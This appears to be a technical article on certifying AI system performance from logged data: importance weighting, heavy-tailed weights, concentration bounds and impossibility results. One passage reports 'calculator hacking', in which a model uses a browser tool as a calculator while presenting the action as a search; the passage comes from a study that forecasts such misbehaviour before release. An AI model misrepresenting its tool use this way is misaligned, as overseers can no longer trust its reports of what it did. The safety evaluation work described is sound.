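# Certifying AI system performance from heavy-tailed logged data with robust mean estimators

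## Logged interactions, reweighting and what a certificate states

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one decision-making system to estimate how well another would perform. Companies use it to compare recommendation and advertising systems, medical researchers use it to compare treatment rules, and its use has recently spread to language models. The usual method weights each recorded interaction by how much more or less likely the new system was to act that way than the old one, then averages the weighted scores. Some interactions can count thousands of times over, so that the average depends on a handful of records. This may be tolerable in a rough comparison, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a system before release, which means stating a level that its expected performance reaches, with a known and small chance of being wrong. Robust mean estimators,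 which are averages designed to limit the influence of extreme values, are one way to address this problem.

A policy is a system described as a rule that assigns a probability to each action it might take in a given situation. The logging policy is the system that produced the records, and the target policy is the new system being evaluated. Much of the literature calls these the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy" (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*). For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply.

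### Why use an old system's records

Testing a new system by running it can be slow, expensive or harmful. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that each live experiment on the advertising side of the Bing search engine needed a complete implementation of the change, typically ran for a couple of months, and competed with other experiments for traffic. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent that works through websites or runs code uses paid model calls in every trial and may do things that nobody can undo. Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, and *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) observes that the ratings a developer already has tend to describe earlier models than the one it now wants to judge.

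Old records can help in two ways. One is replay, which means running the new system on the recorded inputs and scoring its outputs. This works well for an image classifier, because the correct label is known whatever the classifier answers. OpenAI has also applied it to chat models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model, had a candidate model write the next reply afresh, and used a third model to grade the result for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.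 Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in live traffic was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

Replay therefore needs a faithful copy of everything between the action and the score. Often no such copy exists when the score comes from a customer, a patient or a live website. Reweighting instead keeps the logged scores from the real environment and changes only how much each one counts. It requires the probability of each logged action, but no model of the environment.

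To test reweighting directly, Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the threshold that an advertisement had to clear for a prominent position. They recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks and used the weighted records to predict the effect of other thresholds. At the same time, they ran a second slice of traffic with thresholds about 18% lower, and its measured results closely matched the predictions. The two settings were similar, though, and the uncertainty grew sharply for hypothetical thresholds outside the range covered by the experiment.

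### What a log entry must hold

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft service built around records of this kind. Each entry has four parts:

- x, the context: whatever the system could see when it acted
- a, the action it took
- r, the score that followed
- p, the probability with which the logging policy chose a in context x

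The score applies only to the chosen action. If a news site shows a sports story, the log holds the reader's response to that story but not to the politics story the site might have shown instead. This is why the probability p matters, and why a system should record it when it chooses the action. Reconstructing p later may be impossible; for example, commercial language models often do not expose the probabilities of their replies. The recorded action must also be the one that the policy drew. On Microsoft's MSN site, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that a typical system would record only the editors' override, which the policy did not choose.

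A plain average of r estimates how well the old system did. Averaging only the entries with a particular action can give a badly wrong estimate of how well that action would do across all cases. In a classic medical example from Bottou and colleagues, surgeons treated 350 kidney-stone patients with open surgery and 350 with a less invasive procedure, and the success rates were 78% and 83% respectively. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had sent more of the easier cases to the less invasive procedure, so its average partly reflected how ill its patients were. Language-model logs have the same problem when users pick the model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, imagine a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates the summary more favourably than another reader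 would.

### The importance weight

Write π₀(a|x) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in context x, and π(a|x) for the target policy's probability of the same action. The importance weight of a log entry is

w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

An action the target policy takes twice as often as the logging policy gets weight 2, and one it never takes gets weight 0. The weighted return is the recorded score times the weight, w·r. The estimate of the target policy's performance is the average of the n weighted returns in the log.

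The kidney-stone figures illustrate the correction. If doctors chose treatments based only on stone size, we can use the observed shares as their probabilities. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had surgery, so under the policy "operate on everyone" each of those 87 gets a weight of 357/87, or about 4.1. Each surgical patient with large stones gets a weight of about 1.3. The weighted success rate is 83% for surgery and, by the same calculation, 78% for the milder procedure. The ranking has reversed and now matches the ranking within each stone-size group.

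The reason takes two lines. Let r(x,a) be the mean score of action a in context x, and let V be the target policy's expected score. Averaging over contexts x, and over actions as the logging policy draws them,

E[w·r] = Eₓ Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r(x,a)

= Eₓ Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a) = V

The logging probabilities cancel, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value. Unbiasedness does not limit how far the estimate from a single log may be from that value.

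The cancellation requires π₀(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. This condition, called overlap, means that the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy can take. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) calls this version "weak overlap", and even a logging probability of one in a billion satisfies it. Without overlap, the log contains no evidence about some of what the target policy would do.

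Many systems take several actions before anyone can score the result. An agent reads a page, clicks, reads the next page and clicks again. Call the whole run an episode, let T be the number of actions in it, and let hₜ be everything the agent has seen and done up to its t-th action. The probability of an episode is then a product of two kinds of factor: the agent's action probabilities, and the probabilities with which the environment responds. The environment responds to a given history and action in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its factors cancel in the ratio, and what remains is

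w = [π(a₁|h₁) / π₀(a₁|h₁)] × … × [π(a_T|h_T) / π₀(a_T|h_T)]

The proof of unbiasedness also holds with episodes in place of single actions, and the evaluator still needs no model of the environment. However, the weight is now a product of ratios, and its spread grows quickly with T. The same problem arises even within a single reply from a language model. Xiang and colleagues treat the probability of a reply as a product over its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If the target model gives each of 200 recorded tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

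### Certificates, coverage and tightness

A weighted average is a single number with no statement of how wrong it might be. A certificate adds one. It is the statement that V is at least L, where a procedure computes L from the log and satisfies

Pr(L ≤ V) ≥ 1 − δ

V is fixed and unknown, while L varies from log to log. With δ = 0.05, the procedure would make a false statement on at most one log in twenty. The bound is one-sided because the serious mistake before a release is to overestimate the system. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set the problem up this way in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* and tested their method on a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The target policy's true score there was about 0.086 clicks per visitor, against 0.0765 for the policy it would replace. From 2 million recorded episodes, their method certified a score of at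 least 0.077 at 95% confidence, just enough to show an improvement. From 5 million, it certified at least 0.0803.

Coverage is how often the bound is true over repeated logs, and tightness is how close it lies to V. Szepesvári (2021), in *Bandit value estimation as an excuse to get some new concentration inequalities*, sets both as the goal, asking for a lower bound that holds with high probability and has a small gap to the true value. Either is easy to achieve alone. A procedure that always reports "the success rate is at least zero" has perfect coverage, but its bound is vacuous. Reporting the weighted average itself as L may come close to V, but L will then exceed V far more often than δ allows.

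Readers can partly judge how tight a bound is by looking at it, since a bound of 0.1 is clearly a weak recommendation. They can't check coverage from a single log, because a false bound looks the same as a true one. Coverage therefore has to be proved, and some proofs give stronger guarantees than others. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, remark that most methods of off-policy evaluation have at best asymptotic guarantees, meaning that the stated confidence is right only in the limit of infinite data. A certificate needs a guarantee that holds at its own sample size n.

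Even a valid certificate bounds only average performance. A certified success rate of at least 0.80 is compatible with a system that fails the same fifth of users every time and never fails the others. Taufiq and colleagues therefore construct a range that contains the score of one new interaction with a chosen probability. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, strengthen this guarantee so that, with confidence 1 − δ, it holds for the particular log in hand and not merely on average over logs. For pass-or-fail scores, these ranges can be uninformative. If a system succeeds 85% of the time and nothing in the context predicts which attempts will fail, a 90% range has to include both success and failure. A bound on the mean can still be useful for that system, but where one failure would be a disaster, the mean is probably the wrong quantity to certify.

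### The running example

A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. An agent chooses between two actions at every step; A might be answering from memory and B calling an outside tool. The logging policy takes A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, while the target policy takes each with probability 0.5, so overlap holds. Each step with A multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.99, about 0.505, and each step with B multiplies it by 0.5/0.01 = 50. The log contains n = 10,000 independent episodes, each with T = 1, 2 or 3 actions and a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and δ is 0.05.

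| T | B actions in the episode | Probability under logging policy | Probability under target policy | Weight | Expected episodes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9801 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 9,801 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 198 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9703 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 9,703 |
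| 3 | 1 | 0.0294 | 0.375 | 12.8 | 294 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.000297 | 0.375 | 1,263 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 125,000 | 0.01 |

An episode succeeds with probability 0.85 whatever the agent does, so the true value of V is 0.85 for every T. The plain average of the log would estimate V correctly here, but the evaluator has no grounds for trusting it without knowing that the agent's actions don't affect success. If B always failed and A still succeeded 85% of the time, a log with T = 1 would average about 0.84, barely below 0.85, while the target policy's true success rate would be 0.425.

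For comparison, the evaluator could certify about 0.84 from 10,000 direct runs of the target policy, which is roughly the best result we could expect from a log of the same size.

Each bound computed on this example is the estimate's expected value, 0.85, minus the margin the method requires. These bounds show typical widths and are not simulations. The estimate from an actual log can be far from 0.85, especially at T = 3, where about one log in a hundred contains an episode with three B actions. If that episode succeeds, it alone adds 12.5 to the average.

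## Why reweighted averages have heavy tails and standard bounds fail

The weight of 125,000 is so large because its denominator is the probability that the logging policy takes B three times in a row, which happens once in a million episodes. The records with the largest weights are therefore the least likely to appear in the log. With one step, B makes up half of the target policy's actions but only 1% of the log, so about 100 records in a log of 10,000 account for half of the estimate. With three steps, episodes with two or more B actions make up half of the target policy's behaviour, but a log of 10,000 episodes contains about three of them.

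### The second moment and the effective sample size

The second moment of the weights, which is the average squared weight under the logging policy, measures this imbalance. For one step it is

E[w²] = 0.99 · 0.505² + 0.01 · 50² = 0.2525 + 25 = 25.2525

If the two policies were identical, the second moment of the weights would be 1. The steps in the example are independent, so their second moments multiply, giving about 638 for two steps and 16,103 for three. Almost all of each total comes from episodes in which every action is B. With three steps, these episodes contribute 15,625 of the 16,103, though hardly any log contains one.

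Dividing n by the second moment gives the effective sample size:

| T | Largest weight | Second moment of the weights | Effective sample size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.25 | 396 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 638 | 16 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 16,103 | 0.6 |

These figures are rules of thumb, and they overstate the precision of the plain weighted average. At T = 1, a weighted return has a variance of 20.7, compared with 0.1275 for the score of a direct run, so the plain average is about as precise as an average of 61 direct runs. The figure of 396 fits a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n.

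Evaluators often can't compute E[w²] exactly, so they use the weights in the log instead. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated data, gives the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw². Its value always lies between 1 and the number of records, so it can never be 0.6. For a typical log with T = 3, it is about 16. About one log in twenty contains no episode with more than one B, and for such a log the value is about 520. This makes the log look far better than the others, even though it has no evidence on half of what the target policy does.

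Effective sample sizes can be just as small in real logs. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment after a stroke in a Korean registry, with six possible treatments and two decision points per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people, so Rhee ruled out reweighting.

The growth with T is exponential, a problem known as the curse of horizon. It can occur even with good coverage of individual actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a logging policy that picks actions uniformly at random and a target policy that is deterministic. With two actions and 20 steps, about one logged episode in a million matches the target policy at every step. That episode gets a weight of 2²⁰, and every other episode gets 0. The log may contain many examples of each choice the target policy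 makes, but reweighting whole episodes uses only the complete matches.

More randomness in the logging policy therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the effective sample size depends on how often the logging policy takes the target policy's actions. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this for policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. When the logging policy ranked people by the same score as the target policy, making it less random only lowered the median effective sample size from 56% of the records to 52%. When the logging policy tended to choose differently from the target policy, the median fell to 19%.

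### Infinite moments and merely enormous ones

The second moment is also a measure of distance between the two policies. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = ln E[w^α] / (α − 1)

with the average again taken under the logging policy. For α = 2 this is simply the logarithm of the second moment, so the effective sample size equals n·e^(−D₂). In the running example the divergence is 3.23 per step, and it adds up over steps while the second moment multiplies. Small differences accumulate in the same way. Two language models with a divergence of only 0.05 at every token reach 10 over a reply of 200 tokens, which means a second moment of about 22,000.

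The second moment of the weights is finite when there are finitely many possible actions and steps and overlap holds, because there is then a largest weight. It can be infinite for continuous distributions, whose ratio is often unbounded, as Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021) point out in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. For example, suppose that both policies draw a drug dose from a normal distribution with the same mean. If the target policy's variance is at least twice the logging policy's, the second moment is infinite. The moment of order 1.5 stays finite until the target policy's variance is three times as large.

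An infinite second moment slows the convergence of the weighted average. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) bounds the average's error when only a moment of order α between 1 and 2 is finite. The bound shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α). Halving it takes four times the data when α = 2, which gives the usual 1/√n rate, and eight times the data when α = 1.5.

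A language model chooses among finitely many tokens, so for replies of limited length every moment of the weights is finite. This helps little in practice if the largest weight is so rare that no realistic log contains it. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) examined this problem in logs from the advertising company Criteo, comparing the logging policy with one that picks uniformly at random. The researchers drew between 10,000 and 100,000 subsamples at each of several sizes and found that the spread of the average weight shrank more slowly than 1/√n as the subsamples grew. At these sample sizes, the weights behaved as if their variance were infinite, though it may have been finite.

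### Four standard bounds

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns, X̄ their average, s² their sample variance and σ² their true variance. Let b be the largest value a weighted return can take. For scores between 0 and 1, b is the largest possible weight.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

L = X̄ − b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The bound requires independent returns and a known b. It uses nothing else about the data, so the margin must be wide enough for the worst distribution between 0 and b. At T = 1 the margin is 50 × 0.0122 = 0.61, so the lower bound is 0.24.

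The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil uses the sample variance as well:

L = X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The largest weight is now divided by n instead of √n. At T = 1 the two terms are 0.124 and 0.043, and the lower bound is 0.68. The last term allows for error in s², which may be too small if the log happens to lack large weights. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, warn that substituting s² for σ² in a formula that assumes a known variance does not always give a valid interval. If σ² is known, the corresponding formula uses 1/δ instead of 2/δ and 1/3 instead of 7/3, and the bound rises to 0.73.

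The difference between b/√n and b/n becomes large as b grows. To certify a success rate of 0.5 at T = 2, an evaluator would need about 76 million episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and about 125,000 with empirical Bernstein.

Anderson's inequality does without b. Sort the returns so that z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, and set z₀ = 0. Then

L = Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · max{0, 1 − i/n − ε}, with ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The idea is that the share of returns above any given level in the log is, with high probability, within ε of the true share at every level at once. The bound subtracts ε from each of these shares. It requires returns that are never negative and that all come from the same distribution, so Thomas and colleagues note that it does not apply to a log pooled from several logging policies. Only the largest observed return matters. In their simulated mountain-car task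 that was about 316, whereas the largest possible return was about 10^9.4.

The drawback of Anderson's bound is that it discards the top ε of the distribution, which is 1.36% for 10,000 records. At T = 1, successful episodes with B make up 0.85% of the log, so the bound discards all of them, which removes half of the target policy's value and leaves 0.42. At T = 2 and T = 3, successful episodes with at least one B make up 1.7% and 2.5% of the log, so the bound keeps part of their contribution.

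Cantelli's inequality is the one-sided form of Chebyshev's. An average with variance σ²/n exceeds its true mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

L = X̄ − σ · √((1 − δ) / (δn))

The largest weight affects the margin only through σ. At T = 1, σ is 4.55, so the margin is 0.20 and the lower bound is 0.65.

| Bound | What the evaluator must know | How the largest weight enters | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
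|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | b | b/√n | 0.24 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Empirical Bernstein | b | b/n | 0.68 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Anderson | returns are never negative and share one distribution | largest observed return only | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Cantelli | σ, or an upper limit on it | through σ | 0.65 | vacuous | vacuous |

At T = 3, the margins are about 1,530 for Hoeffding, 111 for empirical Bernstein and 5 for Cantelli, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Anderson's bound is the second loosest at T = 1 but the only informative one at larger T, which suggests that discarding the top of the distribution can be reasonable.

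Cantelli's bound assumes a known variance. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an evaluator can replace σ² with E[w²], which is at least as large and depends only on the two policies' probabilities. At T = 1, using E[w²] = 25.25 in place of σ² = 20.7 lowers the bound from 0.65 to 0.63. For complicated policies, however, Metelli and colleagues observe that E[w²] can be hard to compute even when the evaluator knows both policies. Estimating it from the logged weights runs into the same heavy-tail problem, made worse because squaring the weights makes the tail heavier. At T = 3, a log without a triple-B episode typically gives an estimate of about 480, while the true value is 16,103.

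*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2011) shows that the sample variance may be a poor guide to the true variance, even when the mean is known. Its bound depends on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. The kurtosis is 3 for normal data and about 115 for the weighted returns at T = 1. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the true variance could then be up to 1.9 times the sample variance. At T = 2 the kurtosis is about 11,300, and the argument gives no upper limit on the true variance for logs of fewer than about 226,000 episodes.

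### Normal, Student-t and bootstrap intervals

Most analysts would instead use Student's t bound, X̄ − t·s/√n, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the average. For a one-sided 95% bound from a large sample, t is about 1.645, and the bound is the same as the normal one. At T = 1 it gives 0.78, much better than 0.68, and needs neither b nor σ. However, its guarantee is only asymptotic because it relies on the central limit theorem.

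With about 100 B episodes in the log at T = 1, the approximation is reasonable. At T = 3, the log contains on average about three episodes with two B actions and usually none with three. The sample standard deviation is then typically about 20, while the true value is 117, so the interval is too narrow. The average also tends to be too low because the rarest episodes are missing, and this centers the interval too low.

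In this example, the two-sided 95% interval covers the true value of 0.85 in about 72% of logs. If the log contains no successful episode with two or more B actions, the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.46. If it contains one such episode, with exactly two B actions, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.80. The interval misses the true value in both cases, which together account for about 28% of logs.

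In all of those misses, however, the interval lies too low, and a certificate uses only the lower end. The one-sided t bound holds in more than 99% of logs here. It could exceed 0.85 only if a log contained an unusually large number of heavy episodes, but these also inflate s, which lowers the bound. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh describe the same pattern in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* for nonnegative weighted returns, where t lower bounds fall below the true value much more often than the stated confidence requires. They call the method "semi-safe" because it relies on a reasonable but false assumption.

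A t bound can also overstate a system's success rate. Suppose the evaluator weights failures instead of successes, which is natural when the log is a list of incidents. The average of the weighted failures is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, which is 0.15 here, and a certificate now needs an upper bound on that rate. A log at T = 3 contains on average 0.45 failed episodes with two or more B actions, and about 64% of logs contain none. In those logs the average is about 0.075 and the 95% upper bound is about 0.09, so the evaluator would certify a success rate of at least 0.91 for a system whose true rate is 0.85. Coverage is about 36%, whereas the same formula on the same data gave more than 99% when successes were weighted. When a log is missing the records with large weights, the certificate is too cautious if those records are successes and too optimistic if they are failures.

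The bootstrap replaces the normal approximation with resampling. The analyst draws n records from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this many times and takes the bound from the spread of the results. This helps with skewed data. Theocharous and colleagues report that a refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, gives lower bounds that hold about as often as intended. But resampling can only repeat records in the log, so in the 64% of logs without a heavy failure, no resample contains one either. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, accordingly describe bootstrap bounds as having an error rate of approximately δ, rather than at most δ.

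In simulated tasks, where the true value is known, researchers can measure coverage directly. *CoinDICE* (2020), which proposes another kind of interval, computed 200 intervals per setting, each from a freshly sampled log, and counted how many contained the true value. Its intervals were narrower and had more accurate coverage than existing ones, including Student's t and bootstrap intervals.

Li's benchmark shows that the weighted average can be unreliable even with modest weights. It used five datasets, including two real marketing experiments, and simulated the logging policy, so its probabilities were known exactly. It kept those probabilities above 0.02, which caps the weights at 50, the same maximum as in the one-step example. With the most decisive logging policy, Li counts the weighted average as failing in 8% of settings when the logging policy ranked people by the target policy's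 own score, and in 32% when its choices were least aligned with the target policy's. Real logs can have much larger weights, so this is probably a relatively mild case.

### Why small error probabilities are so expensive

A certificate for a dangerous system might need δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05. For normally distributed data, this widens the margin by a factor of only 1.5, because the margin grows like √(ln(1/δ)). Cantelli's margin grows roughly like 1/√δ, so it widens by a factor of about 7. At T = 1, Cantelli's margin becomes 1.44, which makes the bound vacuous.

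Better mathematics cannot remove this cost as long as the estimator is the ordinary average and the variance is all that the evaluator knows. Catoni proves it with a simple example. Let each record be 0 except with a small probability, when it equals nη or −nη with equal chance. If exactly one of the n records is not zero, the average is off by exactly η. To give the records variance v, the probability of a non-zero value has to be v/(n²η²), so the chance that a log contains exactly one is close to v/(nη²). Setting this equal to δ gives

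η ≈ √(v / (δn))

This error matches Chebyshev's bound up to a factor close to 1 for small δ, so a much smaller bound cannot hold for every distribution with variance v.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) carry the construction over to importance weights. For scores of size at most 1, they exhibit a pair of policies for which, with probability at least δ, the plain weighted average misses the true value by at least

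√((E[w²] − 1) / (δn)) · (1 − eδ/n)^((n−1)/2)

provided that δ is below 1/e and n is large enough. The second factor is about 0.93 at δ = 0.05. Identical policies make the expression zero, as they should, since all the weights are then 1. The dependence on δ is polynomial, in contrast to the logarithmic dependence of a sub-Gaussian error, and in their 2025 article the same researchers prove a similar result for the average that divides by the sum of the weights.

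This is a worst case, and the worst pair of policies changes with δ and n. An evaluator who also knows a moderate b can get a better bound from the same average. At T = 1 and δ = 0.001, empirical Bernstein certifies 0.58, because b = 50 rules out the single catastrophic record that the construction relies on. At T = 3, the largest weight is far too big to rule out such a record.

The weakness is easy to overlook because the mean squared error does not reflect it. Catoni notes that the ordinary average is already worst-case optimal by that criterion, and for any fixed distribution with finite variance, its defects vanish as n grows. But a certificate has to hold at a finite n for a distribution that the evaluator does not know.

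## What no method can certify without assumptions

Every guaranteed bound in the previous section needed a fact from outside the log, such as the largest possible weight, a limit on the variance, or the knowledge that returns are never negative. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

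### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

The theorem concerns the class of distributions that the evaluator regards as possible. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists its three conditions:

- every distribution in the class has a finite mean
- every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class
- a mixture of any two distributions in the class also belongs to it

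Suppose a procedure produces a range that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in such a class. The theorem implies that the range must also contain any other given number with probability at least 1 − δ, so it provides no information about the mean.

The proof for a lower bound L is short. Take any distribution F in the class and any number m, however low. Construct a second distribution G that draws from F with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε, and choose the mean of that other distribution so that the overall mean is m. A sample of n records from G contains only draws from F with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and nobody could then tell it from a sample of F. Since L may exceed the mean of G with probability at most δ,

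(1 − ε)ⁿ · Pr_F(L > m) ≤ Pr_G(L > m) ≤ δ

The evaluator cannot rule out any ε, because a more extreme value can always offset a smaller probability. Therefore Pr_F(L > m) ≤ δ. This holds for every m, so the procedure must report minus infinity with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, adding a value of −850,000 that occurs once in a million records lowers a mean of 0.85 to about 0, but about 99% of logs with 10,000 records don't contain that value. Analysing one of those logs can't show whether the value is possible, so an evaluator needs other grounds to exclude it.

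Collecting records until the evidence looks conclusive doesn't help, because the theorem also covers procedures whose stopping point depends on the data collected so far. Knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't help either, since the class of all distributions with finite variance meets the three conditions. Weighted returns often have finite variance, but a certificate requires a numerical bound on that variance.

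This also explains why Student's t bound has only an asymptotic guarantee. For any one distribution with finite variance, its coverage approaches 95% as n grows, but no single n is large enough for all such distributions. Suppose a record equals p with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p) with probability p, so that its mean is zero. With p = 0.00001, about 90% of logs with 10,000 records contain only the value p. The sample variance is then zero and the t lower bound is p, which is above the true mean. Multiplying all the values by a million increases the error from 0.00001 to 10.

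### What an evaluator can assume instead

Each assumption that avoids the impossibility result breaks one of its three conditions. A known range or sign rules out some values of the mean. A limit on the variance or kurtosis rules out some mixtures, because adding a rare, extreme value raises both.

| Assumption | What the evaluator can certify | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Returns lie in a known range | lower and upper bounds | the margin depends on the largest weight, which is 125,000 at T = 3 |
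| The variance, or a lower moment, is below a known limit | lower and upper bounds | the limit has to come from outside the log |
| The kurtosis is below a known limit | lower and upper bounds | the same, and the kurtosis is about 1.1 million at T = 3 |
| Returns are never negative | lower bounds only | the log does not reveal how loose the bound is |

The third option does not require the evaluator to know the scale of the data. *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) widens the usual normal interval enough to guarantee coverage at every sample size, and the extra width disappears as n grows. But in the running example, a limit that allowed for the kurtosis at T = 3 would be very weak for a log of 10,000 episodes.

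Even for pass-or-fail data, where the range is known, Derumigny and colleagues prove that no procedure can both guarantee its coverage at every sample size and have coverage that approaches exactly the stated level uniformly over all success rates. A guaranteed certificate will therefore be somewhat too cautious for some systems.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and harm scores

If returns are never negative, a record missing from the log can only raise the mean, so it can't make a lower bound false. At T = 1, for example, 85% of the weighted returns are at least 0.505. Hoeffding's inequality certifies that the true share is at least 83.8%, so the mean is at least 0.838 × 0.505 = 0.42, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Anderson's bound applies the same reasoning at all thresholds at once.

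Statistical model checking estimates properties of a system by simulating it many times. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) proves that a bound of Anderson's type is valid at every sample size and comes arbitrarily close to the true mean as the sample grows, provided the mean is finite. The sample size needed for a tight bound depends on the unknown distribution, so a user can't tell when they have reached it.

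An upper bound on the same quantity is impossible without a further assumption. The Bahadur–Savage proof also works with a huge positive value, which shows that a valid upper bound would have to be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a rare outcome, with a probability of about one in a thousand, dominates the expected reward. With 500 runs, the normal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. Their survey included five existing tools with a default method for expected rewards from a fixed number of runs, and only two of those methods had a guarantee.

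This asymmetry matters for safety because the logged score may measure harm instead of success. Let C be a harm score between 0 and 1. To show that the target policy's expected harm is below some level, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the mean of w·C. Since w·C is never negative and can be extremely large, this is the case where an upper bound is hardest to get.

The solution is to score the absence of harm. Since C is at most 1, the score 1 − C is never negative, and neither is its weighted version. Under overlap,

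E[w·(1 − C)] = 1 − (expected harm under the target policy)

If L is a valid lower bound on the left side, expected harm is at most 1 − L, with the same confidence.

In the running example, let C be 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one, so that expected harm is 0.15 and 1 − C is the success score used so far. At T = 3, Anderson's lower bound of 0.26 certifies that expected harm is at most 0.74. This bound is weak, but it holds at the stated confidence level, whereas the t upper bound on weighted failures was well below the true 0.15 in most logs. With 1 − C, a failed episode contributes zero whatever its weight, so it doesn't matter whether the log happens to include the failures with large weights.

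The evaluator has to subtract before weighting, which gives w·(1 − C). Weighting first gives 1 − w·C, which also has the right mean but can be as low as −124,999 at T = 3, so it has no useful lower limit.

The method requires a known maximum harm, so it can't, for example, bound an expected financial loss when the loss has no known limit. It also doesn't always give the tightest bound. At T = 1, where the largest weight is only 50, empirical Bernstein applied directly to the weighted failures certifies that harm is at most 0.25, compared with 0.32 through 1 − C. The direct bound is tighter here because failures are less common than successes, so their weighted scores have a smaller variance. An evaluator should choose between the two bounds before seeing the results, or divide δ between them.

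### The smallest error that any estimator can guarantee

Suppose now that the evaluator knows the variance. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, prove a limit on what this knowledge can achieve. In the form given by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, it states that for any estimator there is a distribution with variance σ² on which, with probability at least δ, the error exceeds

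σ · √(ln(1/δ) / n)

The proof compares two distributions. Under the first, a record is c with probability p and otherwise 0. Under the second, it is −c with probability p and otherwise 0. Their means are pc and −pc, and both have variance σ² = c²p(1 − p).

A log that consists only of zeros has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under either distribution. Whatever number the estimator returns for that log, it must be at least pc away from one of the two means, because the means are 2pc apart. Under that distribution, the estimator is off by at least pc with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. Choosing p = 1 − δ^(1/n) makes this probability equal to δ, and the error is then

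pc = σ · √(p / (1 − p)) = σ · √(δ^(−1/n) − 1) > σ · √(ln(1/δ) / n)

The last step holds because eˣ − 1 is greater than x for positive x. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, p is about 0.0003. A log contains three non-zero records on average, and one log in twenty contains none.

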